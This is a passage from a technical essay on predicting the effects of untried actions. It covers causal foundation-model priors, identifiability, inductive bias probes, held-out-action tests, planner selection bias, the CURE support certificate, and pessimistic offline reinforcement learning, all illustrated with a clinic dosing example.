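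CausalFM provides priors for several sets of assumptions. According to Ma and colleagues, CausalPFN, which Vahid Balazadeh and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers only cases where the records include all the confounders. Do-PFN's prior includes worlds with hidden confounders, and the user doesn't have to say whether there are any.

Robertson and colleagues want Do-PFN to give a wide distribution when the records leave a causal effect open, and in a test with a hidden confounder its uncertainty was well calibrated. This goal is reasonable, and arguably better than confidence based on a false assumption. But the test worlds were simulated, like the training worlds, and they acknowledge that performance on real data depends critically on how well the prior captures real causal relationships.

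The theorem concerns unlimited data, and in practice the difference can be small. Ma and colleagues compared the three models' root mean squared error in estimating effects on ten synthetic datasets. The average error was 0.515 for CausalFM, 0.557 for CausalPFN and 0.586 for Do-PFN, with standard deviations of about 0.2. On a dataset with real participants and simulated outcomes, Do-PFN's error was 0.482 and CausalFM's was 0.478. A user with an ordinary amount of data might not notice which model had the inconsistent prior.

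### The limit of unlimited data

If the records leave several worlds open, a PFN still has to converge to something. Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, work out what. They use a prior that covers every causal model whose observed variables have finitely many values. Let $\Psi$ be the effect of interest, $D_n$ a table of $n$ records and $P_M$ the distribution that the true world $M$ gives to the records. As $n$ grows, the network's prediction $q$ converges to the prior $\Pi_0$, restricted to worlds that match this distribution:

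$$q(\Psi\mid D_n)\to \Pi_0(\Psi\mid P_M).$$

As records accumulate, they determine $P_M$ more precisely and rule out the worlds that don't match it. The remaining worlds all give the records the same probability, so their relative weights stay as the prior set them. This is why the clinic's odds stayed at nine to one and the threat survived in the dogmatic prior. Bellot and Dhir show that a sufficiently flexible and well-trained network has the same limitation.

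*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a network that estimates how changing each column of a table would change the outcome. When the records don't determine an effect, the network's estimate converges to an average over the worlds that match the records, weighted only by the prior.

If all relationships are linear and the noise follows a normal distribution, the records generally don't show which variable causes which, though they can with other kinds of noise. In simulations on tables with five features, the correlation between FADO's estimates and the true effects was 0.79 with normal noise and 0.98 with other noise. Even 0.79 was well above the 0.62 of the best competing method, so the prior supplied useful guesses where the records didn't determine the answer. Those guesses were useful because the test worlds resembled the training worlds.

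One way to avoid relying on these guesses is to report only the range of possible effects. Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, train a network to predict the lower and upper bounds directly. They considered predicting a distribution for the effect itself but rejected this because the distribution's shape inside the bounds comes entirely from the prior, and a user could easily mistake a tall peak at 0.15 for evidence.

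Bellot and Dhir keep the distribution but use its outer limits as bounds. With unlimited data, these bounds converge to the exact range that the records allow. In tests with two yes-or-no variables and 400 records, the average range was 0.63 wide, so most of the scale was still possible. An established sampling method gave the same average width but took about 60 times as long as the network.

### From hidden confounding to untried actions

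Most of these results concern hidden confounding, but the clinic's problem is missing support. CausalFM builds positivity into its priors, so every treatment has a nonzero probability in every simulated world. A network trained on these worlds will therefore treat an action that never appears in the clinic's records as missing by chance, even if the clinic's policy rules it out.

The argument about equal probabilities carries over. It requires only that several worlds match the records and disagree about the effect, for whatever reason. Strictly, Bellot and Dhir's convergence theorem does not cover the clinic, because it holds for "almost all" worlds under the prior, and their prior gives zero probability to worlds in which an action never occurs. But the step that keeps the relative weights fixed doesn't depend on that assumption, so it also applies to World A and World B.

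In one respect, missing support is worse than confounding. For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, the standard bound on the recovery rate if everyone received the treatment is

$$P(\text{treated, recovered})\ \le\ \text{recovery rate}\ \le\ P(\text{treated, recovered})+P(\text{untreated}).$$

If half the patients received the drug and 60% of those treated recovered, the recovery rate had everyone received it would lie between 0.30 and 0.80, even with severe hidden confounding. If nobody received it, that rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

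The CausalFM theorem also has a counterpart for missing support. To make the forecast for dose 10 converge to the truth, a designer would normally have to remove from the prior every world that matches the clinic's three recovery rates but gives the wrong rate at dose 10. A prior containing only constant multipliers on the odds would do this, and the forecast would converge to 0.96. If World B were the true one, however, this prior would exclude it. A prior that included both kinds of curve would be safer, but its forecast would depend on the weight it gave each kind.

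Such weights can come from settings that look minor. Bellot and Dhir generate a random causal diagram for each simulated world, and one setting controls how often one variable directly affects another. If a designer lowers that frequency, the trained network will tend to give more weight to the possibility that an untried action has no effect.

Some developers of these models themselves say that pretraining only moves the assumptions. In *CDFM*, Qiao, Cai and colleagues (2026) present a network that infers which variables cause which. They cite a proof that any joint distribution of two variables is compatible with either one causing the other, and conclude that a foundation model's role is "not to remove assumptions". They say pretraining moves the main difficulty from choosing an algorithm to generating suitable synthetic data.

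### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law of gravity

The proofs apply to models with an explicit prior. With other pretrained models, researchers have to infer the bias from how a model extrapolates. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) did this for a network trained on planetary orbits.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, but it predicted the remaining forces poorly.

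Next they trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that described its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including

$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),$$

which doesn't even depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

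The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the network saw only positions, rounded to about 0.014 times the earth-sun distance. A planet's mass affects these positions mainly by making the sun wobble, and even Jupiter moves the sun by only about 0.005 times that distance. The network may therefore have had little information about the masses it needed to predict forces. That could explain some of the strange formulas, though probably not the absence of an inverse-square law.

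The experiment still shows that accuracy on one task need not carry over to a closely related one. Many internal rules can produce the same orbits, and the training loss measured only errors in position.

### What an inductive bias probe measures

Vafa and colleagues also propose a more general test, called an inductive bias probe. The researcher chooses a world model to test for, such as Newtonian mechanics. They then train the network on many small datasets whose answers depend only on the state in that world model, and examine how it extrapolates from each one. If the network's inductive bias matches the world model, it should treat inputs with the same state alike and usually distinguish inputs with different states.

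One experiment used sequences of moves along a line with five positions. Right-left and right-right-left-left both end at the starting position, so any question about the final position should get the same answer for both. Pretraining on move sequences made all five network designs answer more consistently when two sequences ended at the same position. For the LSTM, an older design, the share of matching answers rose from 0.46 to 0.78.

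In the board game Othello, the pretrained networks' top choices were legal about 90% of the time, but pretraining made every design worse at distinguishing different boards. The transformer's score fell from 0.84 to 0.62. The networks tended to treat boards as the same if they had the same legal next moves. The choice of training task had shaped this bias, because the networks had been learning to predict moves, and the difference between two such boards often doesn't affect which moves are legal.

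The probe has practical value, because networks that scored higher also learned new Othello tasks better. But it compares a network only with the world model the researcher chose, so a low score doesn't identify the network's actual bias. The result also depends on the small datasets used.

A high score also cannot show that the bias is correct for an untried action. The clinic could probe a model and find that it extends dose-response curves as in World A, but the clinic would still not know whether it was in World A. These networks were also small and learned from a single domain, so the experiments are fairly weak evidence about models trained on most of what people have written.

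### Are learned assumptions better than chosen ones?

A defender of the escape view can accept all of this and still argue that pretraining does more than move the assumptions. Someone who picks a Lipschitz constant by hand may rely on a few remembered cases, whereas a pretrained model's bias can reflect thousands of real outcomes. In the drug example, the shared-rate prior and 200 trials raised the predicted probability of toxicity from 0.50 to 0.75. If 75% of such drugs really are toxic, this change reduces the average log loss from 0.69 to 0.56. Similarly, in the forecasts of machine-learning experiments, language models ranked proposed changes usefully even without records of related ones.

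This seems right, and anyone who holds the relocation view concedes a lot by accepting it. An assumption supported by 200 comparable drugs is much better than one supported by nothing, even though neither follows from the clinic's records. The advantage shrinks as the untried action becomes less like anything in the training data.

The defender can also argue that moving an assumption makes it easier to test. For example, researchers can use existing results to check whether drugs in the same family tend to have similar high-dose effects. With a PFN, they can also change the prior and see how much the prediction changes.

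Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026) formalize this idea in *Computational Identifiability*. A researcher specifies a prior over worlds and has a computer search for a method that estimates an effect accurately enough, instead of proving that the data determine the effect. The effect counts as identifiable if some method in the search comes within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$. This lets researchers study small samples and unusual mixtures of data that no theorem covers.

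In the clinic example, however, the prior alone can determine whether recovery at dose 10 is identifiable. If $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1 and World B has a prior probability of 0.9, a method that always answers 0.05 is exactly right with probability 0.9, so recovery counts as identifiable even with no patient records. If both worlds have probability 0.5, no method succeeds, because their recovery rates are 0.91 apart and the records don't distinguish them. Bynum and colleagues state that identifiability in their sense is conditional on the prior.

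Tests on real data are also possible, but they may check less than they seem to. Flaxman and colleagues applied FADO and CausalPFN to 124 randomised trials, and their estimates had correlations of 0.85 and 0.96 with the trials' measured effects. But in a randomised trial, subtracting one group's average outcome from the other's is enough to measure the effect, and the networks had both groups' outcomes. The test shows that the networks can approximate this subtraction on real data, which is a sensible minimum requirement, but it doesn't check their assumptions about hidden confounders or untried actions.

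A harder test exposed a fault in FADO. Flaxman and colleagues added a column to the data from a marketing experiment. The column was a noisy copy of the outcome, so changing it could have no effect. FADO estimated a large effect for this column, 1.03 standard deviations, and almost none for the marketing email itself. The result gives the designers something specific to correct in the prior or the training. Researchers could find this error because they knew the right answer, which they would not know for an action nobody has taken.

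Each part of the defender's reply also applies to a different kind of model. Large language models have biases shaped by vast amounts of real data, but nobody can list the possible worlds those biases allow or the weight each world gets. A PFN's prior can be inspected, but its designers mostly write it by hand, and its training data are synthetic.

A designer could try to get both advantages by training a PFN on simulated drugs that behave like the 200 real ones. The clinic could then see how many of the simulated drugs become toxic at high doses, and question the choice of those 200.

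## When it is justified to rely on such a prediction

Suppose a doctor asks whether the clinic's forecast of 0.96 for dose 10 is legitimate. She could mean three different things.

She may be asking whether the number follows from the records and the stated assumptions. It does if we assume a constant multiplier on the odds, but the derivation is equally valid in World B, where the forecast is wrong. Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that technical labels can hide this dependence on assumptions. The label "off-policy" means only that the analyst is studying a different rule from the one that produced the data. It does not supply the assumptions that connect the data to the rule being studied.

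She may instead want to know whether forecasts made this way usually turn out right. The answer depends on results for other drugs and doses. A large network can have an excellent record even if nobody can write down its assumptions.

Finally, she may want to know whether to give a patient dose 10, which also depends on what an error would cost. If a success gains one unit and a failure loses $K$ units, acting pays on average when the probability $p$ of success satisfies

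$$p > \frac{K}{K+1}.$$

A forecast that is right 95% of the time is reliable enough to act on if a failure would do nine times as much harm as a success would do good, since the chance of success then needs to be above 90%. If a failure would do 99 times as much harm, the chance needs to be above 99%, and the forecast is not reliable enough.

### Testing a method on actions with known results

A held-out-action test measures a method's track record. The tester might hide 100 actions with known results from the method. The tester should remove every record of these actions, because predicting an action's results is much easier for a method that has seen the action even a few times.

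Suppose the method is right on 95 of the 100 held-out actions. To apply this result to a 101st action, the tester has to assume that it is exchangeable with the others, meaning that it could just as well have been one of the held-out ones. The target is then like a random draw from all 101 actions. If the method would be right on $k$ of them, its chance of being right on the target is $k/101$, whatever the actions are and even if the tester doesn't know how any of them works. With 95 successes in 100, a 95% confidence interval for the method's long-run success rate runs from 0.89 to 0.98.

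The same reasoning gives a margin of error. Suppose 96 of the 100 forecasts were within 0.08 of the true recovery rate. If the target's error is ranked with these 100 errors from smallest to largest, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places. The chance that it is also within 0.08 is therefore at least 96/101, or about 95%.

Whether the target is exchangeable depends largely on why nobody has tried it. If the clinic has never given dose 10 because its supplier was out of large tablets, the assumption of exchangeability is plausible, since the shortage has nothing to do with how patients would respond. If doctors avoided dose 10 because it looked dangerous, the assumption is probably false.

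For example, suppose the method is right for 98% of doses below a drug's toxic threshold, but for only 20% of doses above one. If 4% of the doses that doctors were willing to try lie above a threshold, the method's success rate in the test is

$$0.96\times 0.98+0.04\times 0.20\approx 0.95.$$

If 60% of the doses that doctors avoided lie above a threshold, its success rate on those doses is

$$0.40\times 0.98+0.60\times 0.20\approx 0.51.$$

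The tester can reduce this problem by holding out actions that more closely resemble the target. For example, the tester could hide the highest dose anyone gave of each drug rather than a random one, or hide only doses that some doctors had considered too risky. But somebody still gave each of those doses, perhaps because of reassuring evidence that is missing for dose 10.

The clinic can check whether dose 10 resembles the held-out actions in every recorded respect, but not whether it resembles them in its outcome. A held-out-action test therefore replaces an assumption about the shape of the dose-response curve with an assumption about which actions belong in the same group. People can often judge the second assumption better, since they may know why nobody tried the action.

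### When a planner picks the highest score

A planner that scores many untried actions and takes the highest-scoring one also breaks exchangeability, even if the actions it chooses from are just like the held-out ones. An action can score highest because it is good or because the model overrated it, and the overrating of the chosen action tends to grow as the planner compares more actions.

Suppose a model forecasts recovery rates for untried treatments. The true rates average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the model's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.10. Both are normally distributed and independent of each other. For a treatment picked at random, the forecast is within 0.20 of the true rate about 95% of the time. The table shows the average result when the planner picks the treatment with the highest forecast.

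| Treatments compared | Forecast for the chosen one | Its true recovery rate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

The search finds better treatments, but the forecast rises much faster than the true rate. With 100 candidates, the forecast for the chosen treatment is within 0.20 of the true rate only about 35% of the time, even though the model has the same 95% record as before.

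If the clinic knew both standard deviations, it could correct the forecast. The errors have four times the variance of the true rates, so four fifths of the winner's lead over the average is error, and a forecast of 0.78 should shrink to about 0.56. But the clinic would have to assume how much the true rates of untried treatments vary. Alternatively, a tester can copy the planner's selection by hiding the results of 100 known actions at a time, letting the planner pick the action with the highest forecast, and checking only that one. But 100 such checks on separate batches require 10,000 known results.

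Choosing the action with the highest average is also risky when actions have only a few real trials. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem in which the best action always earns 1/2, while each of the others earns 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. If the records contain one trial each of 20 inferior actions, the chance that at least one of them earned 1 is over 99%, and its average is then 1. An analyst who picks the highest average will almost certainly choose an action that earns 0.25 on average over one that earns 0.50. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that this rule can earn almost 0.3 less than the best action on average, however many records there are, even when the best action makes up over 90% of them.

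### CURE: checking support before trusting a planner

A planner could avoid some of these errors by checking how well the data cover a decision before acting on it. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) propose CURE (Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore), a method for planners that use world models. Such a planner generates a video of what each candidate action would do, scores the result, and prefers the best-scoring actions.

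CURE starts from a limit on the planner's regret, which is the average amount by which the best available action would have done better. For a situation $x$ and action $a$, let $\hat u(x,a)$ be the predicted score, $\pi$ the planner's policy, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $\pi_b$ the logging policy. The planner's support weight is $\alpha_\pi(x,a)=\pi(a\mid x)/\pi_b(a\mid x)$, which is large when the planner favours actions that are rare in the data. Then

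$$\text{Regret}(\pi)\ \le\ \varepsilon\,\|\alpha_{\pi^*}-\alpha_\pi\|\ +\ \mathbb E\bigl[\hat u(x,a^*)-\hat u_\pi(x)\bigr].$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures the model's error in comparing actions, averaged over the training data, and the double bars denote a root mean square over the same data. The last term is the predicted score of the truly best action $a^*$ minus that of the planner's choice. It can't be positive if the planner always chooses the action with the highest predicted score.

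Suppose such a planner always takes the usual action, but another action is always better. The first term is then

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{1}{\pi_b(\text{usual})}+\frac{1}{\pi_b(\text{better})}}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.02$, the regret is at most 0.09 if the better action makes up 5% of the data and the usual action makes up the rest. If the better action makes up 0.5%, the bound rises to 0.28. If the better action never appears, the bound is infinite, however accurate the model is on the actions in the data.

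Nobody knows the best action in advance, so CURE compares the planner with each alternative. It takes the planner's predicted advantage over the alternative and subtracts an allowance for model error and weak support. A model passes if no single alternative, used in every situation, could beat the planner by more than a chosen tolerance. CURE also has a version for individual decisions, but it considers only alternatives with enough support, so a decision that passes may still be worse than an action nobody has tried.

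Kim and colleagues tested the method on several tasks, including a simulated version of Language-Table, in which a robot pushes a block towards a target. The simulator could carry out every candidate action, so they knew the true regret. They scaled regret so that the best action scores 0 and a random action averages 1. The 22% of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Selecting the same share of decisions by the visual accuracy of the predicted video gave a regret of 0.49, worse than the 0.26 for the decisions left out.

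Part of the gap between 0.06 and 0.38 comes from separating datasets with good support from those with poor support. In the dataset with the best support, 25% of the recorded actions departed from the logging policy's default, and 37% of decisions passed. In the dataset with the worst support, only 0.5% departed from the default, and 4% passed. When Kim and colleagues looked only at decisions from a single trained model, the correlation between the certificate and regret weakened from −0.67 to −0.40. The certificate was still useful in that comparison, while visual accuracy had almost no correlation with regret.

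### Why rare actions and missing actions need different remedies

Giving rare actions more weight in training can improve a model's predictions for them. Suppose there are ten actions and one of them makes up 1% of the data. Weighting all ten equally multiplies that action's errors by ten, so 100 recordings count as if they were 1,000. This can't help with an action that has no recordings, because there are no errors to multiply.

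In the Language-Table simulation, when 5% of recordings departed from the default, this reweighting lowered regret from 0.25 to 0.17. Adjusting the weights towards the planner's own choices lowered it to 0.14. When only 0.5% departed from the default, spread over many alternatives, regret stayed between 0.72 and 0.73 with or without reweighting. On two other tasks, however, reweighting lowered regret by 0.23 and 0.13 at the same 0.5% level, so it can sometimes help even when such data are scarce.

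More computation didn't solve the problem either. When the planner using the reweighted and adjusted model scored 128 candidates instead of 16, its regret fell from 0.39 to 0.18 at the 5% level. At the 0.5% level, the standard model's regret rose from 0.75 to 0.77 with the same increase. Averaging several predicted videos for each action reduces random variation, but not errors that all the videos share.

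CURE's remedy for missing support is to carry out the missing actions. For each action $b$ in situation $x$, it calculates how many recordings are missing:

$$\text{shortfall}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{n}{kM}-n_b\right\},$$

where $n$ is the number of recordings, $k$ is the number of actions, $M$ is the largest acceptable weight, and $n_b$ is $n$ times the estimated probability that the logging policy takes $b$ in situation $x$. With 10,000 recordings, ten actions and $M=10$, every action needs a share of at least 1%, or 100 recordings. An action with 40 recordings lacks 60, and an action that nobody has taken lacks 100. If the model rates such actions below the planner's choice, CURE collects new recordings in proportion to these shortfalls, since the data cannot back up that rating.

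With 300 new recordings, this rule (CURE) lowered regret in the poorly covered Language-Table simulation from 0.73 to 0.29. In a comparison of collection rules, CURE gave a regret of 0.30, while trying the action the model rated highest in each scene gave 0.34. Trying the actions with the most uncertain predictions gave 0.38, no better than collecting more data from the old policy. Spreading the trials evenly over all actions did almost as well as CURE, at 0.31, because nearly every action lacked data.

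The trials account for much of CURE's success when support is poor. Across four tasks, its average regret at the 0.5% level was 0.385 with new recordings and 0.605 without them. One of these tasks used real robot video. Nobody could go back and carry out the other actions, so a separate model estimated their results, and the evidence from that task therefore depends on a second prediction about untried actions.

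### Pessimism as an assumption about untried actions

Someone who cannot collect new data can still choose cautiously. Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse a simple pessimistic rule for rewards between 0 and 1. It scores each recorded action by its average reward minus a penalty,

$$\hat r(a)-\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal A|/\delta)}{2N(a)}},$$

where $N(a)$ is the number of times the action appears, $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $\delta$ is a small allowed probability of error. Suppose the records contain 980 trials of the usual action, with an average of 0.50, and one trial each of 20 others. With $\delta=0.001$, the usual action scores 0.43 and an action with one success scores −1.31. The planner therefore ignores the lucky result.

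An untried action gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1, so its score is −1. It therefore ranks above an action with a single success, though both rank far below the usual action. The score would make no sense as a forecast, since no reward is below 0. Its only purpose is to keep the planner away from actions without data.

At the clinic, dose 10 would get −1 in both World A and World B. The rule's preference for dose 3 is therefore an inductive bias, since it treats the untried dose as bad without evidence from the records. The bias may be sensible, but the clinic needs a reason for it, such as a belief that most large departures from normal treatment do harm.

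The guarantee for this rule depends on a coverage condition. A policy $\pi$ meets it if there is a finite number $C^\pi$ such that

$$\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\le C^\pi\quad\text{for every situation } s \text{ and action } a,$$

where $d^\pi$ is how often the policy would produce the pair and $\mu$ is how often the pair occurs in the data. This is a fairly weak requirement, because the data have to cover only the policy in question and not every possible one.

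The clinic gave dose 3 to a third of its patients, so the policy of always giving dose 3 has $C^\pi=3$. With a million records, four candidate doses and $\delta=0.01$, there is at least a 98% probability that the pessimistic rule will do at most 0.009 worse than that policy. The policy of always giving dose 10 has no finite $C^\pi$. In World A, where always giving dose 10 is best, the theorem guarantees only that the rule does at most 1 worse, which is true of any rule when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

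Coverage may not be enough when decisions come in sequence. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study problems in which the data cover every reachable situation and action well and the analyst knows that one of two candidate value functions is correct. They prove that the number of records needed to find a good policy can still grow at least as fast as the cube root of the number of possible situations. With a trillion situations, that is 10,000 times a constant. Some of the data in their examples come from situations that no policy can reach, which makes it harder to learn what happens in the reachable ones. Under stronger assumptions about the value functions or the data, fewer records would be enough.

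### What pessimism gives up

An agent that avoids every untried action also misses the good ones. Ni (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience*, objects that pessimistic methods treat actions outside a dataset as bad when they are merely uncertain. This matters most when training on old data is only a first stage. If that stage leaves an action with almost no chance of being selected, the agent will rarely try it later and may never discover its value.

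Ni illustrates this with an agent that has 100 chances to choose between two options, after training on data from only one of them. He trains an ensemble of models whose predictions are similar for the familiar option but differ for the other. A pessimistic agent penalises options for which the predictions differ, and with a large enough penalty it never picks the unfamiliar one. Ni favours an agent that averages the predictions, explores when that seems worthwhile, and changes its choice if the results are poor.

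This is a strong argument when mistakes do little harm and the agent can learn from them. But the training data contain nothing about the unfamiliar option, so the range of predictions for it must come from how someone set up the ensemble. The alternative to pessimism therefore has its own inductive bias. Ni accepts pessimism for policies that will not learn further once in use, and says that trying unseen actions can be unacceptable in healthcare or finance.

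Pessimism can also do harm when it is uneven. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that its structure matters more than its amount. Suppose two hospital wards treat similar patients, but only one has ever used dose 2. A pessimistic rule would lower the score of dose 2 in the other ward, even if the difference between the wards is medically irrelevant. A model trained on these scores may then learn to treat the ward as relevant.

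Weltevrede and colleagues trained networks to move a simulated robot arm to the centre of a circle from four positions around it, 90 degrees apart, then tested them from other positions. They lowered the training scores either in the same way at every position or in a way that broke the symmetry. When the largest reduction was 1, about the size of the maximum return, both networks performed perfectly in training. In new positions, the network trained with symmetric reductions scored 0.99 and the other scored 0.68. With reductions ten times larger, the symmetric network still scored 0.99 and the other fell to 0.23, though it was also failing in training.

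The experiment tests familiar actions in new situations, on one simple task. It also requires someone to know which situations are equivalent. This is easy for a rotated robot arm, but a hospital would have to argue that its wards are interchangeable.

### An agent that avoids unprecedented events

Pessimism can also guard against disasters that nobody has thought to describe. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that ranks possible worlds by their posterior probability. It takes worlds from the top of the list until their total probability exceeds a chosen level $\beta$, then picks the policy whose worst result across those worlds is best. Like Mentee, it can hand control to a mentor, which it does when the mentor might do much better.

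Suppose a clinic following this rule assigns probability 0.96 to World A and 0.04 to World B. With $\beta=0.95$, it considers only World A and gives dose 10. With $\beta=0.97$, it also considers World B and stays with dose 3. The clinic's caution therefore depends on both $\beta$ and the prior.

The main safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened and that a computer can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. Let $\mu$ be the true world, and let $\mu_E$ be a world that is identical until $E$ happens and gives no reward afterwards. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, the two worlds fit the agent's experience equally well, and their relative probability stays at its initial value $c_E$. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps $\mu_E$ on its list, so causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. It then chooses something else or asks the mentor. The probability that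 the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world.

The proof uses the same kind of hypothesis as the dogmatic prior, in which a threat of permanent punishment stopped an agent from trying anything new. Here that threat keeps the agent safe. The designer doesn't have to describe the disaster in advance, but $\beta$ may need to be very close to 1. If the true world has a prior probability of 0.01 and $c_E=0.001$, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta=0.9999999$.

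The theorem also applies to beneficial events. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave both a first successful operation and a first catastrophe to its mentor, because both are unprecedented. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will eventually do at least as well as the mentor, and it can do better by choosing more often among the actions the mentor takes. They assume that the agent's list of worlds includes the true one, and they say the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of worlds.

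### Actions that nobody can undo

Some actions can't be tested first, because the test itself would do permanent harm. No method of learning can remove this risk in every world. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors. In one possible world the left door leads to a trap with no exit, in another the right door does, and the agent can't tell the two worlds apart beforehand. Whichever door it picks, it will be trapped in one of them. Cohen and Hutter cite such traps as the reason no agent can have a guaranteed limit on regret in general environments.

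Without a trial, a decision-maker can use bounds. If an action's worst possible result under a well-supported assumption is still better than the alternative, it makes sense to take the action without knowing the exact result. For example, the assumption that recovery varies smoothly with age put the recovery rate on dose 3 among the neighbouring clinic's 85-year-olds between 54% and 66%. If only 40% of them recover on the current treatment, dose 3 is better even at the low end of that range. The first clinic's interval for dose 10 runs from 0% to 100%, which is too wide to justify choosing that dose.

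A decision-maker can also reason by analogy with irreversible actions that others have taken. This is a held-out-action test with real cases, and high stakes make it very demanding. If a failure would do 99 times as much harm as a success would do good, the chance of failure must be below 1% for the expected good to exceed the expected harm. At the 95% confidence level, a method with no errors on 100 exchangeable cases could still have a true error rate of nearly 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 cases without an error. Few irreversible actions have 300 close comparisons, so the case for acting usually also needs some knowledge of the mechanism, such as a laboratory test of how a drug affects liver cells.

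Otherwise the decision-maker can abstain, which may mean waiting, giving the usual treatment or asking someone better informed. Abstaining is most attractive when it keeps the action available and new evidence is likely. It is much less attractive when delay also has irreversible effects. If only 2% of patients recovered on the usual treatment, dose 10 would give a better chance of recovery in both World A and World B, so a clinic that waited for a reliable forecast would lose patients in either world.
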